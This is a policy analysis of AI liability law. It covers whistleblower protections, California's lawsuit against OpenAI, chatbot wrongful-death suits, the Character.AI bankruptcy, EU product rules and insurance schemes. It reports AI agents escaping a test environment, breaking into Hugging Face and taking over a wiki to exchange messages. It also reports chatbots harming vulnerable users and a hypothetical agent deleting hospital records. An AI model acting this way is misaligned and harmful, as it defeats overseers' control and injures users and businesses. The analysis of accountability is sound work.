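Employees can tell the state about problems that never become public. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the breach or danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports, and an employee who successfully sues over retaliation can recover legal fees.

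The weakness is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains test servers and notices that agents have reached the internet might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects many more employees, but only for reporting a violation of law. Careless testing may not be illegal, so an engineer worried about losing their job would want a lawyer's opinion before calling Bonta's office.

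The complaint quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The warning is an opinion about where AI is heading, and it would be much weaker evidence in court than one engineer's account of what managers knew on July 5.

### Is general law enough?

The lawsuit is good evidence that a state can act without a special AI law. The Unfair Competition Law has no definition of a critical safety incident that could exclude the attack, and legislators did not have to foresee agents that exchange messages and break into a company. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June over the dangers of ChatGPT, alleging violations of the state's deceptive practices law, nuisance, negligence and strict liability. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation. Relying on general law also spares smaller developers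 new paperwork.

But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and he could sue only because he knew about it. If the agents had attacked a less vigilant company than Hugging Face, California might not have learned of the attack until OpenAI chose to disclose it. A court also judges past conduct, so developers will learn what counts as adequate containment only when the case ends, perhaps years from now.

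State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that the state could have had audits under way by now. An auditor might not have found the flaw in OpenAI's test environment, but would have had a reason to look before July. Newsom's office answered that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated".

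OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but now wants California to strengthen it. In August it proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover agents that take over a public wiki to exchange messages, since a wiki has little confidential information to expose.

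One objection is that such rules favor OpenAI. The company says its new safeguards have brought "great cost and delays", and Darren Kimura, who runs the AI software company AI Squared, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that similar requirements could become a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. Limiting the new duties to developers above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would answer much of this objection.

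General law seems adequate for punishing a developer that misled the public about a publicly known incident, but it is a poor way to find incidents. General and transparency laws work best together, because SB 53 makes developers publish specific promises and the Unfair Competition Law lets the state seek large penalties if those promises were misleading. A developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less, so California would still need to set minimum content for the frameworks.

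### Attempts to override the states

Congress could undo much of this. In 2025, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a version of it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered too burdensome, and called for legislation to override such laws.

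An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for example by unduly burdening trade between states. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have restricted state regulation of AI for three years, but by early December Congress had not passed it or any other general override of state AI laws.

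Bonta's choice of general law may offer the case some protection from federal preemption. The 2025 proposals made exceptions for laws that treat AI like other products, and a ban on misleading the public applies to car dealers as well as to OpenAI. A similar federal law could therefore block SB 53 and the RAISE Act while *People v. OpenAI* continued. California could then still sue after an incident, but it would no longer receive the reports that might have warned it of one.

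## Lawsuits by injured users and the rules on who pays

The civil penalties in *People v. OpenAI* would go to the state. People hurt by an AI product usually have to sue privately for compensation, and the best-documented attempt is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after ten months of using Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play fictional characters. Character Technologies was much smaller than OpenAI, but the case raised legal questions that any chatbot developer could face.

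### From complaint to settlement

Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Google had employed both men before they started the company and had since rehired them. She alleged that the defendants had designed the chatbots to pass for people and had failed to warn parents, and that her son had become addicted.

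The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway's *Order* (2025) let nearly all of the case proceed and addressed several objections that other AI companies are likely to raise.

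The defendants argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words because users have a right to receive them. Judge Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbots' output was speech at all. The defendants had compared their chatbots to video game characters without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. Another judge could still decide that question in a developer's favor.

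The defendants also argued that the app was not a product. Strict liability in Florida covers defective products, and courts generally don't count words and ideas as products. Conway allowed Garcia to bring product claims over the app's design, including the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the chatbots expressed. This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to the model itself, because the design of a language model largely determines what it tends to write.

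Finally, the defendants said they had no duty to prevent a suicide because they had never had custody of the boy, as a hospital has of a patient. But in Florida, anyone who creates a general and foreseeable risk and can control it must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the danger, and Conway found that allegation sufficient. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

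*Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) reports that in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and four other families on confidential terms and without admitting liability. Garcia's case took seven months to reach Conway's ruling and just under 15 to reach a settlement, which is quick for such a complex dispute. But it produced no verdict, no public compensation figure and no precedent that binds other courts. The lawsuits may have done more to change the product. Under pressure from families and regulators, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by late November 2025.

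### The claims against Google

Google was the defendant most able to pay, so Garcia's theories about its role mattered a great deal.

Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app. In Florida, a company that supplies a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the company substantially helps to build it into a product and thereby makes the product defective. Conway wrote that Google would not be liable just because Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had already published. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied the computing without which the app could not exist.

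Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Google's staff had studied the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier language model that Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on, and in 2021 the company had refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. This research counted against Google because it suggested the company knew what its former engineers were selling. A rule like this could discourage companies from studying dangers, but a company can continue its research and still avoid Garcia's accusation, which was that Google had helped others sell something it thought too risky to release itself.

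Google denied making any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The settlement ended the case before a court could decide whether that was true.

### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But the company also admitted that its business was unsustainable even without the lawsuits, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never rose above $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In August 2026 it was still losing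 $8 million to $9 million a month.

In early December a newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the app at auction with a bid of over $32 million. Only $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Two weeks earlier the same buyer had signed an agreement to buy the app for $10 million, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026), so the auction benefited the creditors. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to some of the technology and certain other assets, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A judge was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

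Together the sales are worth about $52 million, or 2% of the $2.7 billion deal in which, according to Garcia's complaint, Google licensed the company's model in August 2024. Google rehired the founders and hired several key employees at the same time, which Garcia said left behind "a shell of a company". Much of the $2.7 billion reportedly went to shareholders. Creditors can sometimes undo a deal that strips a company of its assets, but they generally have to show that the company received too little in return or that someone intended to cheat them. A developer can therefore give up most of its value before the people it has injured file their claims.

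### What claimants can expect to recover

The bankruptcy filing automatically halted private lawsuits against Character Technologies. States can usually continue consumer protection cases, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy. Injured users become unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after the company pays lenders with collateral and the lawyers and bankers handling the bankruptcy. They probably can't sue the buyer instead, because the company proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (Character.AI Team, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026).

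The two sales should bring in at most $44.7 million in cash. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported company debts of more than $50 million. Suppose that secured lenders and bankruptcy costs take $15 million, leaving about $30 million, and that the other creditors claim $50 million for ordinary debts and $100 million for injuries. These creditors would get 20 cents on the dollar. A family with a $10 million claim would receive $2 million and keep $1.2 million after paying a lawyer 40%. The figures in this example are invented, apart from the sale proceeds, and liability insurance could increase the payouts. But a family with an unsettled claim against the company should expect a small fraction of what a jury might award.

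Claims against Google and the founders could be worth more. The bankruptcy doesn't normally protect these defendants. Since the US Supreme Court's 2024 Purdue Pharma decision, a bankruptcy plan can't cancel claims against such third parties without the claimants' consent. The families would still have to prove Google's role.

The sale may also put evidence at risk. The Character.AI Team says that no accounts of users under 18, or their data, will go to the buyer. This protects children's privacy, but the data includes chats that are central evidence in any lawsuit over a child's death. State officials had concentrated on protecting users, and a draft sale contract left out all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). A company must preserve records that are relevant to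 pending lawsuits, but one with no business left has little money to do so and little to lose if it fails. The bankruptcy judge could order the company to keep a sealed copy of the records for the claimants.

### The suits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, in a California state court. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. By the end of 2025 OpenAI faced at least six suits over deaths, and it has since also faced the eight states' coordinated suits.

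OpenAI defended the Raine case mainly by arguing that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had a long history of suicidal thoughts, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards. The family answered that he had used ChatGPT as its designers intended. The misuse defense is much weaker against the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was not the user and had not agreed to any terms, although OpenAI can still argue that her son's crime caused her death.

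The biggest practical difference from the Character.AI cases is that OpenAI has far more money. A family that wins against OpenAI is much less likely to have to compete with other creditors to be paid, but OpenAI can afford to litigate for years.

### What a claimant must prove

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove a defect instead of a breach.

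Duty may be the easiest of these for a user to establish if other judges follow Conway. Whether a developer owes a duty to strangers is less certain. A developer can foresee that some users will hurt others, but courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crimes.

To prove a design defect in many states, a claimant must show that a safer alternative was practical. For a car, an engineer can point to a stronger bolt. For a language model, an expert might rerun a conversation 1,000 times with the original safeguards and 1,000 times with better ones. If the original model gave a dangerous answer 60 times and the improved version only three, that would be strong evidence. But the expert needs the exact version of the model that the victim used, its hidden instructions and any information it had stored about the user. Developers often retire models, and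 METR's investigators faced the same problem when they could not run OpenAI's deactivated research model.

Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. Garcia's son had been diagnosed with anxiety and a mood disorder, and his therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. A civil court asks whether the product more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a chatbot raises the annual risk of suicide among some group of users from 10 to 15 in 100,000. It then causes a third of the suicides in the group. But based on the statistics alone, the probability that it caused any particular suicide is only 33%, so every family could lose and the company would pay nothing for the deaths its chatbot caused.

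Logs can solve this problem in individual cases. The Raines found their son's conversations after he died, and they allege in their complaint that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. The logs help show that OpenAI could have known of the danger and did not end the conversations. They also tie the product to this particular death, which general statistics about users cannot do. The same logs help the defense, because OpenAI found its 100 referrals to help in them.

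Access to logs is uneven, however. The Adams estate said that OpenAI had refused to hand over the son's full chat history. Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee about chatbots with a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids", so the company can hold a fuller record of a child's last months than the parents do. American claimants can normally demand such records only after they sue. They also need enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss before they can see most of the company's internal documents, and chats alone can't show what the developer knew from its tests.

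Damage is simple to prove after a death but harder to prove when a chatbot has left someone emotionally dependent or given bad financial advice, because courts limit compensation for purely emotional or financial loss. Terms of use may also restrict what a user can claim, although Garcia sought to cancel any contract her son had made as a minor.

### The cost of suing

The parties in the Character.AI cases settled privately, so the families' costs are unknown. As a rough benchmark, the National Center for State Courts estimated in 2013 that taking a malpractice case through trial typically cost about $122,000. A case against an AI developer could easily cost several times as much, because experts have to test models and read thousands of pages of logs.

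Injured people rarely pay such sums themselves. A lawyer usually takes the case for a share of the winnings and gets nothing if the client loses. At a 40% share and a 50% chance of winning, a claim has to be worth more than $610,000 before the lawyer can expect to recover $122,000. If the case costs $500,000, the claim has to be worth more than $2.5 million. Families who have lost a child can find lawyers on these terms. Someone who loses $50,000 because an agent sends a payment to the wrong account probably can't, so a developer could cause thousands of losses of that size without facing many lawsuits.

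### One lost database, three possible payers

Most AI products involve more than one company. Suppose a hospital buys a records agent from a software firm, which built it on a frontier developer's model. A clerk tells the agent to remove duplicate files. It also deletes 40,000 originals, and restoring them costs $3 million. The agent has no money and is not a legal person, so the developer, the software firm, the hospital or some combination of them must bear the loss.

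| What the evidence shows | Who should probably bear more of the loss |
|---|---|
| The developer's tests showed that the model sometimes deleted originals, and it told nobody | Developer |
| The software firm let the agent delete files without confirmation or a backup | Software firm |
| The clerk switched off the confirmation step despite a clear warning | Hospital |
| An intruder hid an instruction in a file that the agent read | Intruder, then whichever company should have guarded against it |

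The hospital would start with its contract with the software seller. Business software contracts often cap the seller's liability at a year's fees, so a hospital that paid $200,000 a year might recover only that much. The hospital has no contract with the developer, so it would have to sue the developer for negligence or a defective product. Many American courts don't allow such suits for purely financial losses, and they disagree about whether deleted data count as damaged property.

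If the hospital got past these obstacles, a jury might put 40% of the fault on the developer, 40% on the software firm and 20% on the hospital. The developer and the software firm would then owe $1.2 million each, and the hospital would bear the remaining $600,000. In many states each defendant pays only its own share, so if the software firm went bankrupt, the hospital would lose another $1.2 million. Other states would let the hospital collect that money from the developer.

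Small cases so far suggest that a company that deploys a chatbot can't blame the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California statute has similarly barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants there can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault.

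Dividing the loss according to what each party controls makes sense, because the developer can fix the model, the software firm can limit the model's permissions and the hospital can keep backups. But the hospital will know very little about the model's training. If the hospital must prove exactly who was at fault, the two companies have a reason to blame each other and disclose as little as possible.

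### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, addresses part of this problem. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. A model developer can be liable as the maker of a component, much as Garcia argued Google was. A substantial update can count as a new product, which could bring some older models under the directive.

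Suppose that one of the hospital's missing records listed an allergy, and a patient becomes seriously ill after receiving the wrong drug. In Europe the patient could sue the software firm, the developer or both. The patient still has to prove a defect, an injury and the connection between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

- Once the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
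- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If a defect is established and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes causation.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

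The company can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the country has excluded this defense. AI developers will probably use this defense often, since they can plausibly say that nobody fully understands their models. A company's terms of use can't limit what it owes the patient. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them.

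The hospital itself can't recover anything under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the law excludes data used for professional purposes. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. It covers medically recognized psychological harm, but claims over a chatbot's words may run into the same problem as in Florida, because under the directive's recitals information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed harmful health advice. Nobody yet knows whether courts will treat a chatbot's advice as information, like the newspaper's, or as a product malfunction.

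The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped the hospital because it covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's harmful output. Industry groups argued that the directive duplicated other laws. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The hospital must therefore rely on its contract and on national law, which varies by member state.

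### American bills in both directions

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the product question by classifying AI systems as products. Victims could sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings, and developers could not use contracts to waive these rights. A company that deployed a model would also be liable if it substantially modified the model or deliberately misused it. The bill would help users like Garcia's son more than it would help the hospital, unless courts read it broadly enough to cover lost data.

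Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model and its design specifications, document its known limits, and keep these materials up to date. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct by the developer. A doctor who relied on a bad answer would remain liable for malpractice.

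Congress has passed neither bill. The SAFE AI Act draft is closer to the Durbin and Hawley approach because it includes liability for models' unintended actions against third parties. It would help someone like Adams only if courts counted a chatbot's conversation with its user as an action against a third party.

### The case for and against safe harbors

Supporters of safe harbors argue that developers can't prepare for a standard that a jury will invent after the accident. Jurors who know that a disaster happened tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was. A clear list of duties would let a small company gain legal certainty by paying to meet them, and could make developers publish information they now keep secret. Fear of lawsuits might also keep a useful medical tool off the market, and courts wouldn't hear from the patients it would have helped.

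A safe harbor that gives developers immunity for completing a list of steps weakens their reason to do anything more. Suppose a $5 million precaution would prevent $20 million in expected harm, and victims would win compensation for half of that harm. A developer facing $10 million in expected damages would take the precaution. If a $1 million audit gave it immunity, it would buy the audit instead and leave the public exposed to the $20 million in expected harm.

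Immunity could also end lawsuits such as Garcia's before they brought any evidence to light.

Medical devices offer a precedent for strong protection from lawsuits, but the conditions are much stricter. In 2008 the Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's most demanding review, which took the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. The RISE Act would require no government review. AI developers that want the protection device makers have should have to accept a comparable review, but no American agency currently has the staff to do this for frontier models.

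A narrower safe harbor would be easier to defend. Legislators could shield a developer that passed a deep audit from punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment. This would give the developer some certainty and a reason to invite auditors in. An injured family could still recover its actual losses and demand the developer's logs.

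## Strict liability backed by compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specializes in AI governance and tort law, proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for the harm their models cause and requiring them to carry insurance. Under his proposal, if an accident could have become a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for that risk.

### Why care isn't enough

If someone blasting with dynamite hits a neighbor with rubble, the blaster has to pay, however careful the work was. The law imposes this strict liability on a few activities because they can do great harm even when done carefully. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that developing frontier AI should be one of them.

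A negligence claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped. But nobody knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe, so a developer could take every precaution a court would expect and still release a dangerous model. Suppose a careful developer's model causes $40 million of harm in an average year, and $10 million of new safety research would halve that. Under a negligence rule, the developer would probably owe nothing for skipping the research, because a court can't blame it for not using a method that doesn't exist yet. Under strict liability, the research would save it $20 million in damages, so it would have a reason to spend the $10 million.

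Victims would also have less to prove. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, calls proof of negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" when the evidence is locked inside a developer's lab.

Neither rule works well for very large harms. Weil's example, in Noema magazine, is an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the death toll was one million or two.

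### The judgment-proof calculation

If a developer with $20 billion in assets has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million. But the developer can't lose more than its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. It would refuse to spend $30 million on a precaution that removed the whole risk. It would also see no benefit in a precaution that cut the damage from $100 billion to $30 billion, because either amount would bankrupt it.

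Compulsory insurance increases the money available to pay claims. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the insurer pays before the developer does and charges a premium equal to its expected payout.

| Compulsory cover | Money available to victims | Developer's expected cost | Expected harm nobody pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | $20 million | $80 million |
| $500 million | $20.5 billion | $20.5 million | $79.5 million |
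| $20 billion | $40 billion | $40 million | $60 million |
| $80 billion | $100 billion | $100 million | None |

No company can buy enough commercial insurance to provide the cover in the last row. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the most a company can buy is about $20 billion. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, but the company did not fund this research.

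Insurance makes the biggest difference to small developers. In this example, a developer with $1 billion in assets faces an expected loss of $1 million, and a $20 billion policy would raise its expected cost to $21 million. In 2025 Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all survive a sudden $20 billion liability, but was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both grown much larger since then.

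A premium gives a developer a reason to take precautions only if they lower the premium. For the developer with $20 billion in assets and a $20 billion policy, a $15 million precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected loss of its own assets by $10 million. The developer should pay for the precaution if the insurer can verify it and cut the premium by another $10 million, but not if the premium stays the same. Outsiders therefore still need to check an insured developer's claims.

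### Punitive damages for near misses

Even with $20 billion of cover, the victims alone would bear $60 million of the expected harm in the example. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes collecting this amount in advance through punitive damages, which would "pull forward" the liability a developer would escape in a catastrophe. A court would award them after a smaller accident that arose from the same danger and that the developer could afford to pay for.

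Suppose the flaw that could cause the catastrophe also has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident. To make the developer face the missing $60 million in expected liability, a court would have to add punitive damages of $60 million divided by 1%, or $6 billion, if the smaller accident happened. A developer with $20 billion could pay that. But if the smaller accident were as unlikely as the catastrophe, the punitive damages would have to be $60 billion. For this developer, the scheme works fully only if the chance of the smaller accident is at least 0.3%.

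The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind. Nobody died, and Hugging Face could presumably price its losses. A court using Weil's rule would also estimate how likely the same containment failure was to cause something much worse, and charge OpenAI for that risk. Without such a rule, Hugging Face had little leverage. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), it asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing for community defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed by early September.

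Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that strict liability and larger punitive damages would both require changes to current American law. The punitive award in the example is 120 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

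A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that never happened. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, cited by the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the median respondent put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. An award based on the 25% estimate would be five times as large as one based on the median.

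Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without preventing a catastrophe. For example, they could train agents not to break into companies that would notice. Weil acknowledges this danger and would base damages heavily on how closely the two risks are linked, so developers would owe the most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. He also concedes that his scheme can't deter a catastrophe that isn't linked to smaller, more likely incidents.

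### Bills in both directions

A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using their models, but it did not pass. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, rests on the same legal theory as Weil's proposal. It would declare frontier AI an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable if an AI model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Victims could collect full damages from any frontier developer that had helped build the model. Developers could not use contracts to shift the liability to their customers.

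The model bill includes neither compulsory insurance nor punitive damages for near misses. It would strengthen deterrence for a disaster costing $5 billion, which a large developer could pay for. For the $100 billion catastrophe, the developer's expected loss would remain $20 million. The bill also would not apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, or to an accident that killed 99 people.

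An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would do nearly the reverse. It would shield frontier developers from liability when their models cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI publicly supported it, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that, to qualify, a developer would have to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published the reports would therefore be protected even if its carelessness caused harm on this scale.

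### How nuclear power insures itself

The Price-Anderson Act has required insurance against nuclear accidents in the United States since 1957. Reactor owners must accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they also lose most of their legal defenses. In return, the law limits how much they owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage.

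Each reactor site must first carry $500 million of private liability insurance. One pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, provides all the cover. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is about $3 for every $1,000 of cover.

If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, wherever it happened. Each owes up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge:

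$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion

The owners pay this second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. Collecting the full amount would therefore take almost seven years, which protects the owners but could leave victims waiting. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for damages above $16.3 billion.

No accident has yet drawn on the second layer of coverage. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, and the insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Victims of that accident got help much faster than people who sue AI companies do.

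Critics call the cap a subsidy because it lets reactor owners avoid paying the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. If a similar accident happened in the United States, owners would pay at most $47.8 billion, leaving taxpayers or victims to bear at least $42 billion. The industry says it still couldn't build reactors without the cap. Both claims can be true, because a cap that the industry needs is also a valuable benefit to it.

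### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

The AI industry has far fewer companies to share a loss than the nuclear industry does. If five frontier developers copied the nuclear amounts, with $500 million of private insurance and $158 million from each developer, they would raise less than $1.3 billion. To match the nuclear total, each would have to promise about $3.2 billion. Allen reports that a July 2026 study by AIUC and others sketched an AI version of the nuclear scheme, with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions.

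Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed a related scheme, shared residual liability, in which frontier developers would cover damages that one of them could not pay. This would give each developer a reason to watch the others, and rivals can recognize a dangerous shortcut better than most outsiders can.

Sharing losses equally through a pool would weaken each developer's incentive to improve its own safety. Suppose five developers each have a 0.1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe that uses up a $20 billion pool. Each member would pay $4 billion after a catastrophe, or an average of $20 million a year, $16 million of which comes from its rivals' risks. If one developer halved its own risk, it would save $2 million a year and the other four would save $8 million in total. To restore the incentive, the pool would have to charge riskier members more, or set safety rules and expel members that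 broke them.

Allen also points out that a nuclear accident happens in one known place, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. Lawyers could spend years arguing over whether those losses counted as one accident. An AI version of Price-Anderson would have to define the event that triggers the pool and specify who decides whether it has happened.

### What insurers sell today

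More than 60 groups of property and casualty insurers have filed to exclude AI from policies, and Allen reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI. In July, the company that writes many American insurers' standard forms confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most business clients hadn't checked theirs.

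Many older policies still cover AI without mentioning it. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that AIUC found more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from conventional policies. AIUC benefits from this conclusion because it sells AI-specific insurance, but its co-authors included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and other insurers. Some businesses that rely on conventional policies may discover only when they make a claim that they have no cover.

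Specialist insurers are starting to fill the gap in coverage. Munich Re pays when an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers errors and regulatory violations up to $25 million per customer. AIUC insures agents for up to $50 million if the customer meets its own safety standard, AIUC-1, which outside evaluators check every quarter. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC's founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer. Because AIUC sells both the standard and the policy, it has a reason to certify as many customers as possible. But it can also lose its own money if it approves a dangerous customer, unlike an auditor who only collects a fee.

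Frontier developers carry little insurance for their size. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay for, and that its prospectus warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can provide.

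| Cover or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Armilla's limit per customer | $25 million |
| AIUC's limit per customer | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks | $300 million |
| Private cover for one nuclear site | $500 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Both nuclear layers, for one accident | $16.3 billion |
| Most commercial cover a company can buy, by Trout's estimate | $20 billion |
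| Catastrophe in the example | $100 billion |

Both companies have reportedly considered captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can set money aside for claims, but the money comes from the developer. Unless the captive buys cover from outside insurers, it adds nothing to what victims could collect.

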